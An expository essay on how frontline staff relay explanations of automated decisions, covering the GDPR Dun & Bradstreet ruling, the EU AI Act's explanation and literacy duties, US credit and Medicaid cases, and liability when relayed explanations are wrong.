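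Medical consent also offers a workable guide to how much to say. Patients need enough information to ask questions or seek a second opinion, and more when the risk is higher. Even a little information can correct a false belief. For instance, judges who use a risk score may assume that it reflects how serious the crime was, when it doesn't. Staff can pass on this sort of fact without understanding the model. A loan officer who knows that the tool can't identify bankruptcies caused by medical bills could tell every customer this affects.

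As examples of how consent has gone wrong, Menon and colleagues say that they have all filled in a long form at the dentist's without reading it, and that hospitals may write such forms mainly to protect themselves from legal claims. Rules that require AI explanations could have the same result. In one study they cite, researchers easily found ways to meet the wording of an explanation policy with poor explanations. Medicine has professional norms to counter this, since senior doctors coach trainees in talking to patients and think less of colleagues who don't respect patients, but developers have no comparable tradition.

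Menon and colleagues also say that informed consent is a better model for explaining individual decisions than for explaining how a system works overall. But individual decisions are what intermediaries struggle most to explain. The paper advises computer scientists and policymakers, and has no advice for staff who must explain a decision without understanding the system. Informed consent is a good argument for giving people reasons, but a clerk can't simply give them the way a doctor does.

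### What each use demands of the speaker

How much a clerk needs to understand depends on whether the customer wants to understand why the decision was made, contest it, or get a different result next time.

Helping someone contest a decision usually requires accuracy more than understanding. Ana needs the exact reasons, the figures behind them and the name of somebody who can review the case. A clerk can pass these on without understanding them, as long as they don't change the wording. "Three overdrafts in the past year" would let her find the bank's mistake, but "problems with your account" might not. If she suspects discrimination, the clerk can't run the tests that would settle the question, but can tell her that and tell her who could run them.

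Advice about applying again has to be true of the model and possible for the customer. The screen might show that Ana would have got the loan after 50 months in her job, which is correct but means waiting another 40 months. A clerk who knew the formula could tell her that a year without overdrafts would be enough, if her income and job stayed the same. By then her overdrafts would no longer count and she would have 22 months in the job, which would bring her score to 652. Bank staff can see that 40 months is a long wait, but to find the better route without guessing, they also need either the formula or a way to run a changed application through the model.

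A customer who wants to understand the decision demands the most from the clerk, because nobody can predict what they will ask. Ana might want to know why three overdrafts outweighed a good income, or why the bank thinks a new job makes her a risk. The first question is about the model and the second is about the bank's reasons for using it, and her page of reasons doesn't cover either. To answer her, the clerk needs most of the abilities on Hills's list, or an available colleague who has them. For some models no such colleague exists, and the clerk can truthfully tell her only which factors the software listed and that nobody at the bank can say for certain how they led to the refusal.

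## Legal duties to explain, and whether frontline staff can meet them

A bank can owe a customer an explanation that none of its counter staff can give. The main legal duties to explain fall on the organisation that makes or uses the decision, and no law described here requires the clerk to understand the model. But organisations usually explain decisions through their staff, so it matters whether someone who can't inspect the model could give the explanation each law requires. Other rules are meant to help the staff themselves.

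| Rule | Who must act | Who benefits | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 15 | Organisation controlling the data | Person affected | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the system | Person affected | Apparently in force, but disputable |
| US rules on refusing credit | Lender | Applicant | In force |
| US rules on cutting public benefits | State agency | Claimant | In force |
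| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Developer and organisation using the system | Staff | In force, in a weaker form |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Developer or organisation using the system | Mainly the organisation and its overseers | From December 2027 for most uses described here |
| US test for clinical software | Developer that wants to avoid device regulation | Clinician | In force |

### A phone contract for €10 a month

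Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them and, if it does, ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice ruled on what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the judgment as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more.

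The agency lost in 2019. By then it had given CK a score and told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain facts about her social and demographic background. The court found that she couldn't tell from this how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, nevertheless decided that the agency had done enough, so CK had to sue again.

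This time a Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert said it should disclose the personal data it used, the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

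The information the agency had sent CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her on the basis of the agency's assessment. The Vienna court therefore suspected that the explanation didn't describe the assessment actually used. It pointed out that the right to an explanation would be worthless if an organisation could satisfy it with incorrect information, and asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

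The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and of its result. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data, concisely and in a way that is easy to understand, even if the system is complicated. The Court reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest such decisions if they don't understand the reasons for them.

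However, the Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that an organisation can't meet the duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person has to be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation Wachter and colleagues proposed eight years earlier.

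If the Vienna court confirms that the two assessments of CK differed, the agency must also explain the difference. An organisation that claims its explanation contains trade secrets must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests in that case. The Court ruled that an Austrian law generally denying people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

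### Whether a clerk could have told her

The duty to explain CK's score fell on the credit agency. An assistant in a phone shop could not have explained it, but the ruling does not depend on whether anyone in the shop could. The ruling built on an earlier judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, that judgment means a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. Without that rule, both companies could deny that they had to explain the score, the agency because it only supplied the number and the phone operator because it only read it.

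A shop assistant could still pass on the agency's answer by reading the customer a sentence such as "with two fewer overdrafts, you would have been accepted", without knowing anything about the model.

The German loan consultants would have failed this standard when they invented an income threshold that the bank had not applied. They might also have failed it by reading out the tool's page, since a customer could not tell from "unstable financial situation" which data the bank had used. The bank would have to improve the page to comply, even if it trained the consultants.

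A customer has to request this information, and the bank can reply by letter. So a bank could give a good explanation to the few customers who request it, while its consultants tell everyone else something different.

The ruling also concerns only decisions based solely on automated processing. In HIIG's traffic-light process, a red result looks like such a decision, but a yellow one probably is not if the analyst really considers the file. A yellow result is harder to classify if the analyst approves whatever the score suggests, and a customer at the counter cannot tell which kind of analyst handled the file.

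### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that fall outside the GDPR right. Its right to an explanation, in *Article 86* as published by the European Commission, applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, so it covers decisions in which a person took part. Annex III includes systems that score people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

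The organisation using the system must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the system played in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

Staff who know nothing about the model can often explain its role quite well. The loan consultant knows that the tool makes the decision and that nobody in the branch can overrule it. The consultants who masked the output kept this from their customers. Consultants can't supply the main elements of the decision from their own knowledge, so these have to come from the explanation output or, if an analyst made the decision, from the analyst.

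The article doesn't specify how much detail an explanation needs. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, says explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation such as "unstable financial situation" would not meet that standard. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc predicts that the right will have limited practical effect, because it is secondary to the GDPR's and covers only high-risk systems. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It therefore adds little for a fully automated refusal, but it could matter a good deal to a job applicant whose recruiter nearly always follows the software.

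It will do less for patients. Most medical software comes under the AI Act through product safety law, which is a different route from Annex III, so Article 86 generally gives a patient no right to hear why a program flagged a scan. (Systems that prioritise emergency patients are an exception.)

### Has Article 86 started to apply?

Austria's social affairs ministry told consumers in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) that they would have the right to an explanation from 2 August 2026. Just before that date, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems for the uses listed in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028.

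The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the general starting date unchanged, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the remaining provisions, except those the EU had postponed, began to apply on 2 August 2026. On a plain reading, people have had the Article 86 right since that date.

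A bank could argue that Article 86 will not apply to any system until December 2027. The article covers "high-risk" systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists, and that lawmakers who postponed so many other provisions by name would have named Article 86 too if they had meant to postpone it. The customer's reading seems slightly better, because the bank's would give Article 86 a starting date with nothing to apply to until December 2027, though a court could reasonably accept either.

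A different provision could exempt some decisions from the duty to explain for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new deadline only if the systems' design later changes significantly. This wording covers the whole Act, not just the postponed sections. Read literally, it would let a bank keep using an unchanged credit model from 2026 without ever having to give anyone an Article 86 explanation. According to the introduction to the amending law, once one unit of a system is on the market, later units of the same type and model are also exempt.

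EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position by digital rights groups, criticises this as an incentive to bring systems to market before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of when they were brought to market. In the long run, a person refused a benefit may therefore have a firmer right to an explanation than a person refused a loan.

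### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or a notice that the applicant can ask for them. A lender can do this in print, so a clerk who knows nothing about the model can meet the requirement by handing over the notice.

The notice can be very short, because the official comment on Regulation B lets a lender name a factor without saying how or why it counted. If a customer asks the clerk whether ten months in a job was too short, or how long would have been enough, the lender was not required to include the answer in the notice.

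Creditors must disclose the actual reasons for a refusal, even when the applicant may not see what a factor has to do with creditworthiness, according to the official comment quoted by the trade association CDIA. If a model considers where people shop, and that was a principal reason for a refusal, the notice must include it. But the lender doesn't have to explain the connection to creditworthiness, so a clerk may have to give an applicant a true reason that neither of them understands.

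One of the CFPB's two circulars on how these rules apply to AI, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with complex algorithms. According to a summary by the law firm Venable (2023), the circular says the duty to explain is the same for every credit decision, including those made with "black-box" models that lenders may not understand well enough to meet their obligations. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

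Under the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders may rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms only if the reasons they tick are specific and are the principal reasons for the decision. Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, objected that the circular conflicted with existing law and created uncertainty. The 2023 circular appears to have outlasted the 2022 one, which the National Consumer Law Center's library marks as withdrawn. The library's description of the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) has no such note.

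The withdrawal doesn't change lenders' duty to explain their decisions. That duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which contain no exception for lenders that don't understand their own models. The circular gave the regulator's reading of the law, so lenders have lost a clear warning about how the regulator would treat not understanding a model as an excuse.

US credit agencies are in a very different position from Dun & Bradstreet in Austria, since an agency in the EU may have to explain a decision that its score determined. Under another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, anyone (including employers, landlords and insurers) who turns a person down because of a credit report must notify them. The notice, which a letting agent might hand to a rejected applicant, must name the agency that supplied the report and state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific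 reasons for it.

Ana, the customer of the invented bank, would learn different things under each set of rules:

| Rule | What her bank might tell her |
|---|---|
| US credit rules | "Overdrafts; length of employment." |
| GDPR, following the 2025 ruling | "We used your income, time in your job and overdrafts. With two fewer overdrafts, we would have approved the loan." |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "A scoring system made the decision and branch staff could not change it. The main factors were your overdrafts and the short time in your job." |

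The clerk could read any of these answers to the applicant without understanding the formula. The applicant would learn what would have got her the loan only from the GDPR answer. She would need the Article 86 answer to learn that arguing with the clerk is pointless.

### What organisations owe their own staff

Article 4 of the AI Act is the closest the EU comes to a duty towards the clerk. It originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff working with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they have had to take measures to support its development, but under the new text they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The duty is still enforceable, and enforcement formally began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

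EU lawmakers justified the change by saying that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. EDRi objects that staff with less training will be less able to challenge an AI system's output, for example when it helps to allocate welfare. Even the original wording would not have guaranteed an explanation of "unstable financial situation" in the loan consultants' case. But a consultant's inability to interpret the page would have been fairly good evidence that the bank had not met its duty, whereas now the bank can point to the course it provided.

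Articles 13, 14 and 26 go further, but they are aimed at other people. Under Article 13, the developer of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output. The developer must also give the organisation instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known limitations and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output. These instructions could contain the track record that loan consultants lack, but Article 13 doesn't require anyone to pass them on to the branch.

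Article 14, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires that the people assigned to oversee a system be able to understand what it can and can't do, guard against relying on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. A clerk who could do all this would be much better at passing on explanations. But the article covers only those "to whom human oversight is assigned", and under Article 26 the organisation chooses them and must pick people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A consultant who can't overrule the tool lacks that authority, so a bank that takes this requirement seriously will probably appoint somebody at head office.

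Article 26 also requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make, or help make, decisions about them. Any clerk can do this in one sentence. Masking would be hard to reconcile with this duty, at least if the bank relied on the consultant to tell people.

All three articles are in the postponed part of the Act and start to apply to lending, recruitment and benefits in December 2027. If Article 86 is already in force, organisations have had to explain their decisions since August 2026, but they do not have to equip anyone to understand those decisions until 16 months after that date.

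### Letting a clinician check the software

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the software is meant to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them when they diagnose or treat a patient.

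Developers can ignore this test and have their software regulated as a device. Those who want to pass it can follow guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which recommends telling clinicians in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data its developers used and how well it performed in validation. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed the guidance for software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but clinicians must still be able to review the basis for that recommendation.

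The one-page summary at the German bank would fail a test like this because it leaves out both the tool's logic and its track record. Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to testing whether the person relaying the explanation understands enough. But it covers only software that advises a professional who then makes the decision, and such decisions were already easier to explain.

Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, so LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina, would remain a regulated device even if it explained every result perfectly. The exemption also gives no rights to a nurse who only passes on a result. The developer has to satisfy the test for the professionals meant to use the recommendation, and the nurse may not be one of them.

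### Home care cuts in Idaho and Arkansas

Two US court disputes over Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, involved staff who could not explain a formula. A state that cuts somebody's Medicaid services must tell them why and let them challenge the cut. These duties come from the programme's rules and from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires fair treatment before the government takes away something a person is entitled to.

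In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities received a yearly budget for their care. An assessor recorded each person's needs, but a formula used that record to set the amount. After the state changed its method in 2011, many budgets fell sharply, and the notices did not explain why. When lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union asked for the formula, the state at first refused, calling it a trade secret.

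While the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, continued, a federal judge blocked the reductions. In 2015 an appeals court upheld that order because the notices had not given people adequate reasons. Once the lawyers had the formula, they could examine how the state had built it. Richard Eppink, who led the case, later said that the state had discarded about two thirds of its records because of errors and gaps and built the formula from the rest. In 2016 the judge ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it violated due process. The state then agreed in a settlement to develop a new one.

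A better notice alone would not have solved this. Even if an assessor had told each person exactly how the formula produced their budget, the calculation would still have been arbitrary. Disclosure was valuable because people who could test the formula finally saw it. The Vienna court's expert similarly wanted CK to be able to test hers.

In Arkansas, nurses used to visit people with disabilities at home and decide how many hours of care they needed. In 2016 the state gave that decision to an algorithm, though nurses still visited and asked the questions. The new system cut care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer who represented people in her position, told *The Verge* in 2018 that when they asked the nurses what had happened, the nurses said it was the computer, not them.

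That answer was honest and told people where the decision had come from, but it gave them nothing they could challenge. The nurses asked many questions, but only about 60 affected the hours. For some people, scoring one point lower on just one of a few of these questions meant losing dozens of hours a month. A nurse who didn't know which questions mattered couldn't explain the cut or know which ones to answer with particular care.

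The algorithm sorted people into groups by fixed rules, like a flowchart, so somebody with the rules could have traced any result. The litigation revealed that the version in use had left out diabetes and that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. The nurses could not have discovered either mistake from the number of hours on the screen.

In 2016 a federal judge found the state's notices inadequate, but the decisive rulings came on different grounds in a separate state case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order against the algorithm because the state had probably not given the public proper notice that it was replacing the nurses' judgement. A lower court struck down the rule the following year. The case established that the agency had to announce and adopt the algorithm properly before using it, not that an agency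 must be able to explain its algorithm to each person.

The courts held the agencies in both states responsible for the notices, the method and the way the agencies had introduced it, but did not require the assessors to learn the formula.

### Are the duties impossible to meet?

An organisation might argue that it can't comply if the law requires the real reasons for a decision, because those reasons don't exist. It might say that nobody can inspect a complex model and see why it refused someone, that two explanation methods may give different reasons, and that the clerk understands neither of them.

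These duties bind organisations, not clerks, just as a company must file accurate accounts even if its receptionist couldn't prepare them. An organisation can have a specialist write the explanation, send it by post, or choose a simpler model. But if the specialists don't know the reason for a decision either, whether the organisation can comply depends on how much explanation the law requires.

The standard suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling does not require full understanding of the model. If a bank reruns Ana's rejected credit application with two fewer overdrafts and the model approves it, the bank can truthfully tell her so, however complicated the model is. An organisation can therefore meet the standard for most credit models, provided that it also tells people which of their data it used.

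Another reason lenders can meet the US credit rules is that the official comment allows more than one way of picking the principal reasons, so a lender doesn't have to prove that its method is the only correct one. The drawback is that two lenders with the same model could both comply and still give Ana different main reasons.

A language model that decides cases by itself is much harder to fit into these rules. Its decision may change when somebody runs the same application again, and its written reasons may leave out what determined the result. An organisation could run many altered applications and report which changes usually affect the result, but this falls short of stating the procedure it actually applied to one person. The Court of Justice has said that complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain. If an organisation can't explain such a model's decisions, the sensible conclusion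 is that it shouldn't use the model to make them, because the choice of model was the organisation's and not the applicant's.

Organisations can therefore meet the duties for most of the systems described so far, though the claim that they can't has some force for language models. But an organisation can fulfil its duty on paper while its staff mislead people in person. Under the GDPR, people have to request an explanation, and they are less likely to do so if they have just heard a plausible reason. The German customer let the matter drop even though he found his consultant's reason odd.

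Staff don't need to understand the model to avoid this. A consultant can say that the tool made the decision, that nobody in the branch can see exactly why, and that the customer can ask the bank in writing for an explanation. This is true, and it helps the customer use these rights far more than an invented income threshold would.

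## Who is liable when a relayed explanation is wrong

Clara, an invented patient, has a mole near her ear. A program at her clinic flags it as skin cancer, and a nurse tells her the result is almost certain. In fact, only 9 of every 98 people the program flags there have cancer, the same 9% as in the earlier screening example. The surgeon could remove the mole straight away or have a dermatologist examine it first. Assuming the nurse has explained the result, the surgeon discusses only the operation. Clara wants the mole out at once. The operation damages a nerve in her face, and the laboratory finds that the mole was harmless.

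A patient who was given a wrong explanation could sue the nurse, the surgeon, the hospital that employs them or the company that made the AI program. Whichever she sues, she will usually have to prove that she would have decided differently if she had known the truth.

### What Clara needed to know before she agreed

The leading British case on consent is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk because serious injury to the baby was far less likely, and because she thought women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby went without enough oxygen and developed cerebral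 palsy.

Under the older test, doctors could keep quiet about a risk if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. Two expert witnesses supported the obstetrician, and Montgomery lost in the Scottish courts. The Supreme Court ruled in her favour and dropped that test. The judges reasoned that whether a patient should hear about a treatment's dangers is not a medical question, though how dangerous the treatment is may be one.

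Doctors must now take reasonable care to make sure patients know about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

The judges also said that patients need to understand how serious their condition is and how the treatment might help. Clara understood neither. There was a 91% chance that she had nothing to treat, and she didn't know that waiting for a dermatologist was a sensible alternative.

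Reading out the program's error rates would probably not have been enough. The judges held that doctors don't fulfil their duty by "bombarding" patients with technical information they can't reasonably be expected to grasp. Most of the gynaecologists Gigerenzer tested could not work out from such rates how likely a patient was to be ill, so a court could hardly expect Clara to do it.

Clara would struggle to prove that the truth would have changed her decision. Montgomery's obstetrician testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean if she had known the risk. But Clara's surgeon could argue that many people would have a mole removed if it had a 9% chance of being cancerous.

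### Whether the surgeon could rely on the nurse

The surgeon might say that explaining the result was the nurse's job. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court considered a similar defence in *Shinal v. Toms*. *Delegation of Physician Responsibility in Obtaining Informed Consent* (2018) summarises the case. In 2007 Megan Shinal had a brain tumour that had grown back. The neurosurgeon Steven Toms met her for 20 minutes and, by his account, discussed removing all of it or only part. She later asked his physician assistant about scarring and radiation, and the assistant also gave her information about the surgery before she signed the consent form. During the operation Toms perforated an artery, which led to a stroke, brain injury and partial blindness. Shinal testified that she would have chosen a less aggressive operation if she had known there was one.

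The trial judge told the jurors that they could consider anything a qualified assistant had told the patient, and they found for Toms. In 2017 the Supreme Court ordered a new trial by four votes to three. The majority held that surgeons must inform patients personally, because without a direct conversation they can't be confident that the patient understands. The majority also relied on a 2002 ruling that the duty belongs to doctors, who have the necessary training and know the patient's history.

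Justice Max Baer dissented. As Robeznieks reports in *Informed-consent ruling may have "far-reaching, negative impact"*, Baer pointed out that the state's statute makes doctors responsible for obtaining consent but does not require them to provide all the information themselves. He thought doctors could leave the conversation to staff and remain liable for it, and he feared the ruling would delay care for seriously ill patients.

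Pennsylvania's legislature reversed the ruling in 2021. According to Stevens & Lee's *Back to 2017*, doctors there can again delegate the task of obtaining consent to qualified practitioners, including physician assistants, some nurses and trainee doctors. The ruling was meant to ensure that the person who knew most gave the explanation, but it sometimes had the opposite effect. While it was in force, the law firm says, nurse anaesthetists could not obtain consent for anaesthesia, so surgeons who weren't experts in it had to explain it instead.

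The judges' disagreement matters less for Clara than it seems. Robeznieks notes that nobody claimed Toms's staff had told Shinal anything false. The court therefore had to decide only whether information from an assistant counted. When the information is wrong, the surgeon could be liable on either view, for not speaking to the patient personally or for what the staff said. The 2021 law may protect the surgeon more, because it lets doctors rely on information that another practitioner has provided, and a surgeon could argue that this includes mistaken information from a nurse.

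The majority also assumed that the surgeon knows more than the assistant. That is true of brain surgery, but Clara's surgeon may know no more than the nurse about why the program flagged her mole. If so, making the surgeon talk to Clara would not have given her a better explanation of the flag.

### Whether Clara had to know that software was involved

Some lawyers think existing consent law covers this. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, start from the rule that doctors must disclose whatever would be material to a reasonable patient's decision. Doctors seldom mention older decision aids, such as automatic heart-trace readers. But in surveys of US adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to know about its use in their care. This is decent evidence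 that people want to be told, but weaker evidence of materiality, since a patient can want to know something that wouldn't change their decision.

Under most of the recent proposals, whether patients must be told about software depends on what it does. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* would require doctors to tell each patient about an AI estimate of that patient's own risk, but not about software that corrected the grammar of a letter. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* similarly argues that under British and EU law, patients needn't understand how the system works but are entitled to know when it plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment. Under either approach, somebody should have told Clara about the program.

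Statutes are patchier. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, explain that since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system. That rule would not help Clara, because she interacted with a nurse. An intermediary can therefore take a patient outside the rule. In Italy she would still have had to be told, because a 2025 law requires disclosure whenever a patient's care involves AI. In the United States, a wave of state bills addresses AI in healthcare, and some of them cover disclosure, according to Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop*.

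Telling patients about the software may not achieve much by itself. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* objects that Mello, Char and Xu's approach repeats privacy law's mistakes by overestimating people's capacity to deal with disclosures. Clara's case suggests a narrower problem, since "The AI is almost certain" discloses the use of AI but might frighten her more than the same claim from a nurse alone. Santangelo and colleagues also want patients to hear about the system's limitations and the possibility of error, and that information would have helped her.

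### Suing the nurse or the hospital

Outside consent law, people can sue over careless false statements. English lawyers call this *negligent misstatement*. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied the Canadian version to a chatbot's statements.

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to Air Canada's chatbot, travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought tickets on that basis, but Air Canada refused a refund because its policy, set out on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel.

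Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- Air Canada made it negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- Moffatt lost out as a result.

The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, this argument would also have excused it from liability for its human staff's mistakes. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 instead of $979.48, so the airline owed the $650.88 difference, plus interest and fees.

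Small claims decisions carry little weight as precedents, and Air Canada defended this case badly, relying on contract terms it never produced. But the reasoning is ordinary law. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. By the same logic, a bank that sends customers an accurate letter may still be liable if a clerk tells them something different at the counter.

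Clara could prove most of the five points quite easily. A hospital owes its patients a duty of care, the nurse's statement was false, and patients can reasonably believe a nurse. It would be harder to prove that the nurse was careless. The nurse probably was if they had learned what a flag means and exaggerated it, but probably wasn't if they had repeated what the hospital's training taught them.

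If the nurse was careless, Clara can usually sue the hospital, because an employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*. It applies only if the employee did something wrong, so if the nurse took reasonable care, Clara would have to show that the hospital itself was at fault, for example because it never trained staff to interpret the program's results. She might also argue that the hospital had a *non-delegable duty*, which is a duty it remains responsible for no matter who carries out the work.

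Hospitals aren't always liable when a doctor fails to obtain informed consent, though. In the 2002 Pennsylvania case, the court held that a hospital is not vicariously liable because it has too little control over how a doctor obtains consent, according to the ruling quoted by Post & Schell. Montgomery, by contrast, sued the health board that employed her obstetrician.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement on how these rules apply to AI, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that the statement finds professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, and that businesses can't escape responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final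 version says more than the draft about non-delegable duties. English courts don't have to follow the statement, but it applies established law and contains little that would surprise a court.

### False reasons at the bank

A loan consultant who masks the output is in a worse legal position than Clara's nurse. The nurse believed what they told her. A consultant who invents an income threshold knows that it is false, and in English law a deliberate lie that causes somebody a loss can amount to *deceit*. (The German consultants worked under German law, which has its own rules.)

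Most customers would gain little from a misstatement claim, because they have to show a loss. Suppose that two of Ana's three overdrafts were the bank's mistake, but the clerk told her that she was refused because her income was too low. Instead of checking her record, she borrowed elsewhere and paid £500 more in interest. If she can prove that the true reason would have led her to the mistake, she could claim roughly £500. Ben's refusal, however, was correct under the bank's formula. If the clerk gives him a false reason and he goes home, he has lost nothing that a court would be likely to compensate. The law of misstatement therefore gives banks little incentive to stop staff from making up reasons for correct refusals.

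### Suing the company that made the program

In the United States, Clara might also argue that the company should have warned her how often a flag is wrong. The company would probably cite the *learned intermediary doctrine*, which Etkin and Joralemon (2026) explain in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*. Under this doctrine, a drug or device maker that adequately warns the prescribing clinician has done its duty to the patient. The clinician must then pass the warning on, and a patient who never hears it can sue the clinician for malpractice or lack of informed consent.

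*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* gives two reasons for the rule. Doctors could translate a general warning into advice for a particular patient, and drug makers had no practical way to warn patients themselves. Neither reason applies well to generative AI. A doctor is less able than the developer to spot what is wrong with a fluent but invented chain of evidence, and the developer could put a warning on the same screen as the advice.

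Even specialists can be poor at catching a program's mistakes. Santangelo and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists read mammograms with AI support. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to less than 20% when the system suggested the wrong category. Even very experienced readers were right in only 45.5% of those cases. If a company's defence is that an expert stands between its product and the patient, that expert may often provide little protection.

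Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, argues that courts which rely on doctors' expertise and regulators' approval will leave more injured patients without compensation. *Beyond Automation* also describes the analogy as strained when an individual clinician can't realistically verify what the system did. It seems fair to count a warning as adequate only if the intermediary can use it. A company that knows most doctors misread lists of error rates, even accurate ones, could reasonably print "about 9 in 100 flagged patients have cancer" next to them, with the figure adjusted for the clinic.

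*Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a vaccine case that Etkin and Joralemon cite for the doctrine, is closer to Clara's situation than any software case decided so far. A baby in Texas caught polio after a nurse at a public clinic gave her an oral vaccine. The nurse had read the maker's warning, but the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings on to parents. A federal appeals court held Wyeth liable even though a health professional had given the vaccine, because no doctor had made a medical judgement about the risks for this child and the company could have foreseen that.

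According to Etkin and Joralemon, the doctrine may still protect the developer when software advises a doctor, but not when it advises patients directly. A nurse who relays an autonomous system's result fits neither case neatly, because the patient is talking to a professional but nobody has exercised judgement about the result. Under the reasoning in *Reyes*, the company should then have to make sure the warning reaches the patient. The company's defence is stronger if a surgeon reviews the case before operating, as Clara's did.

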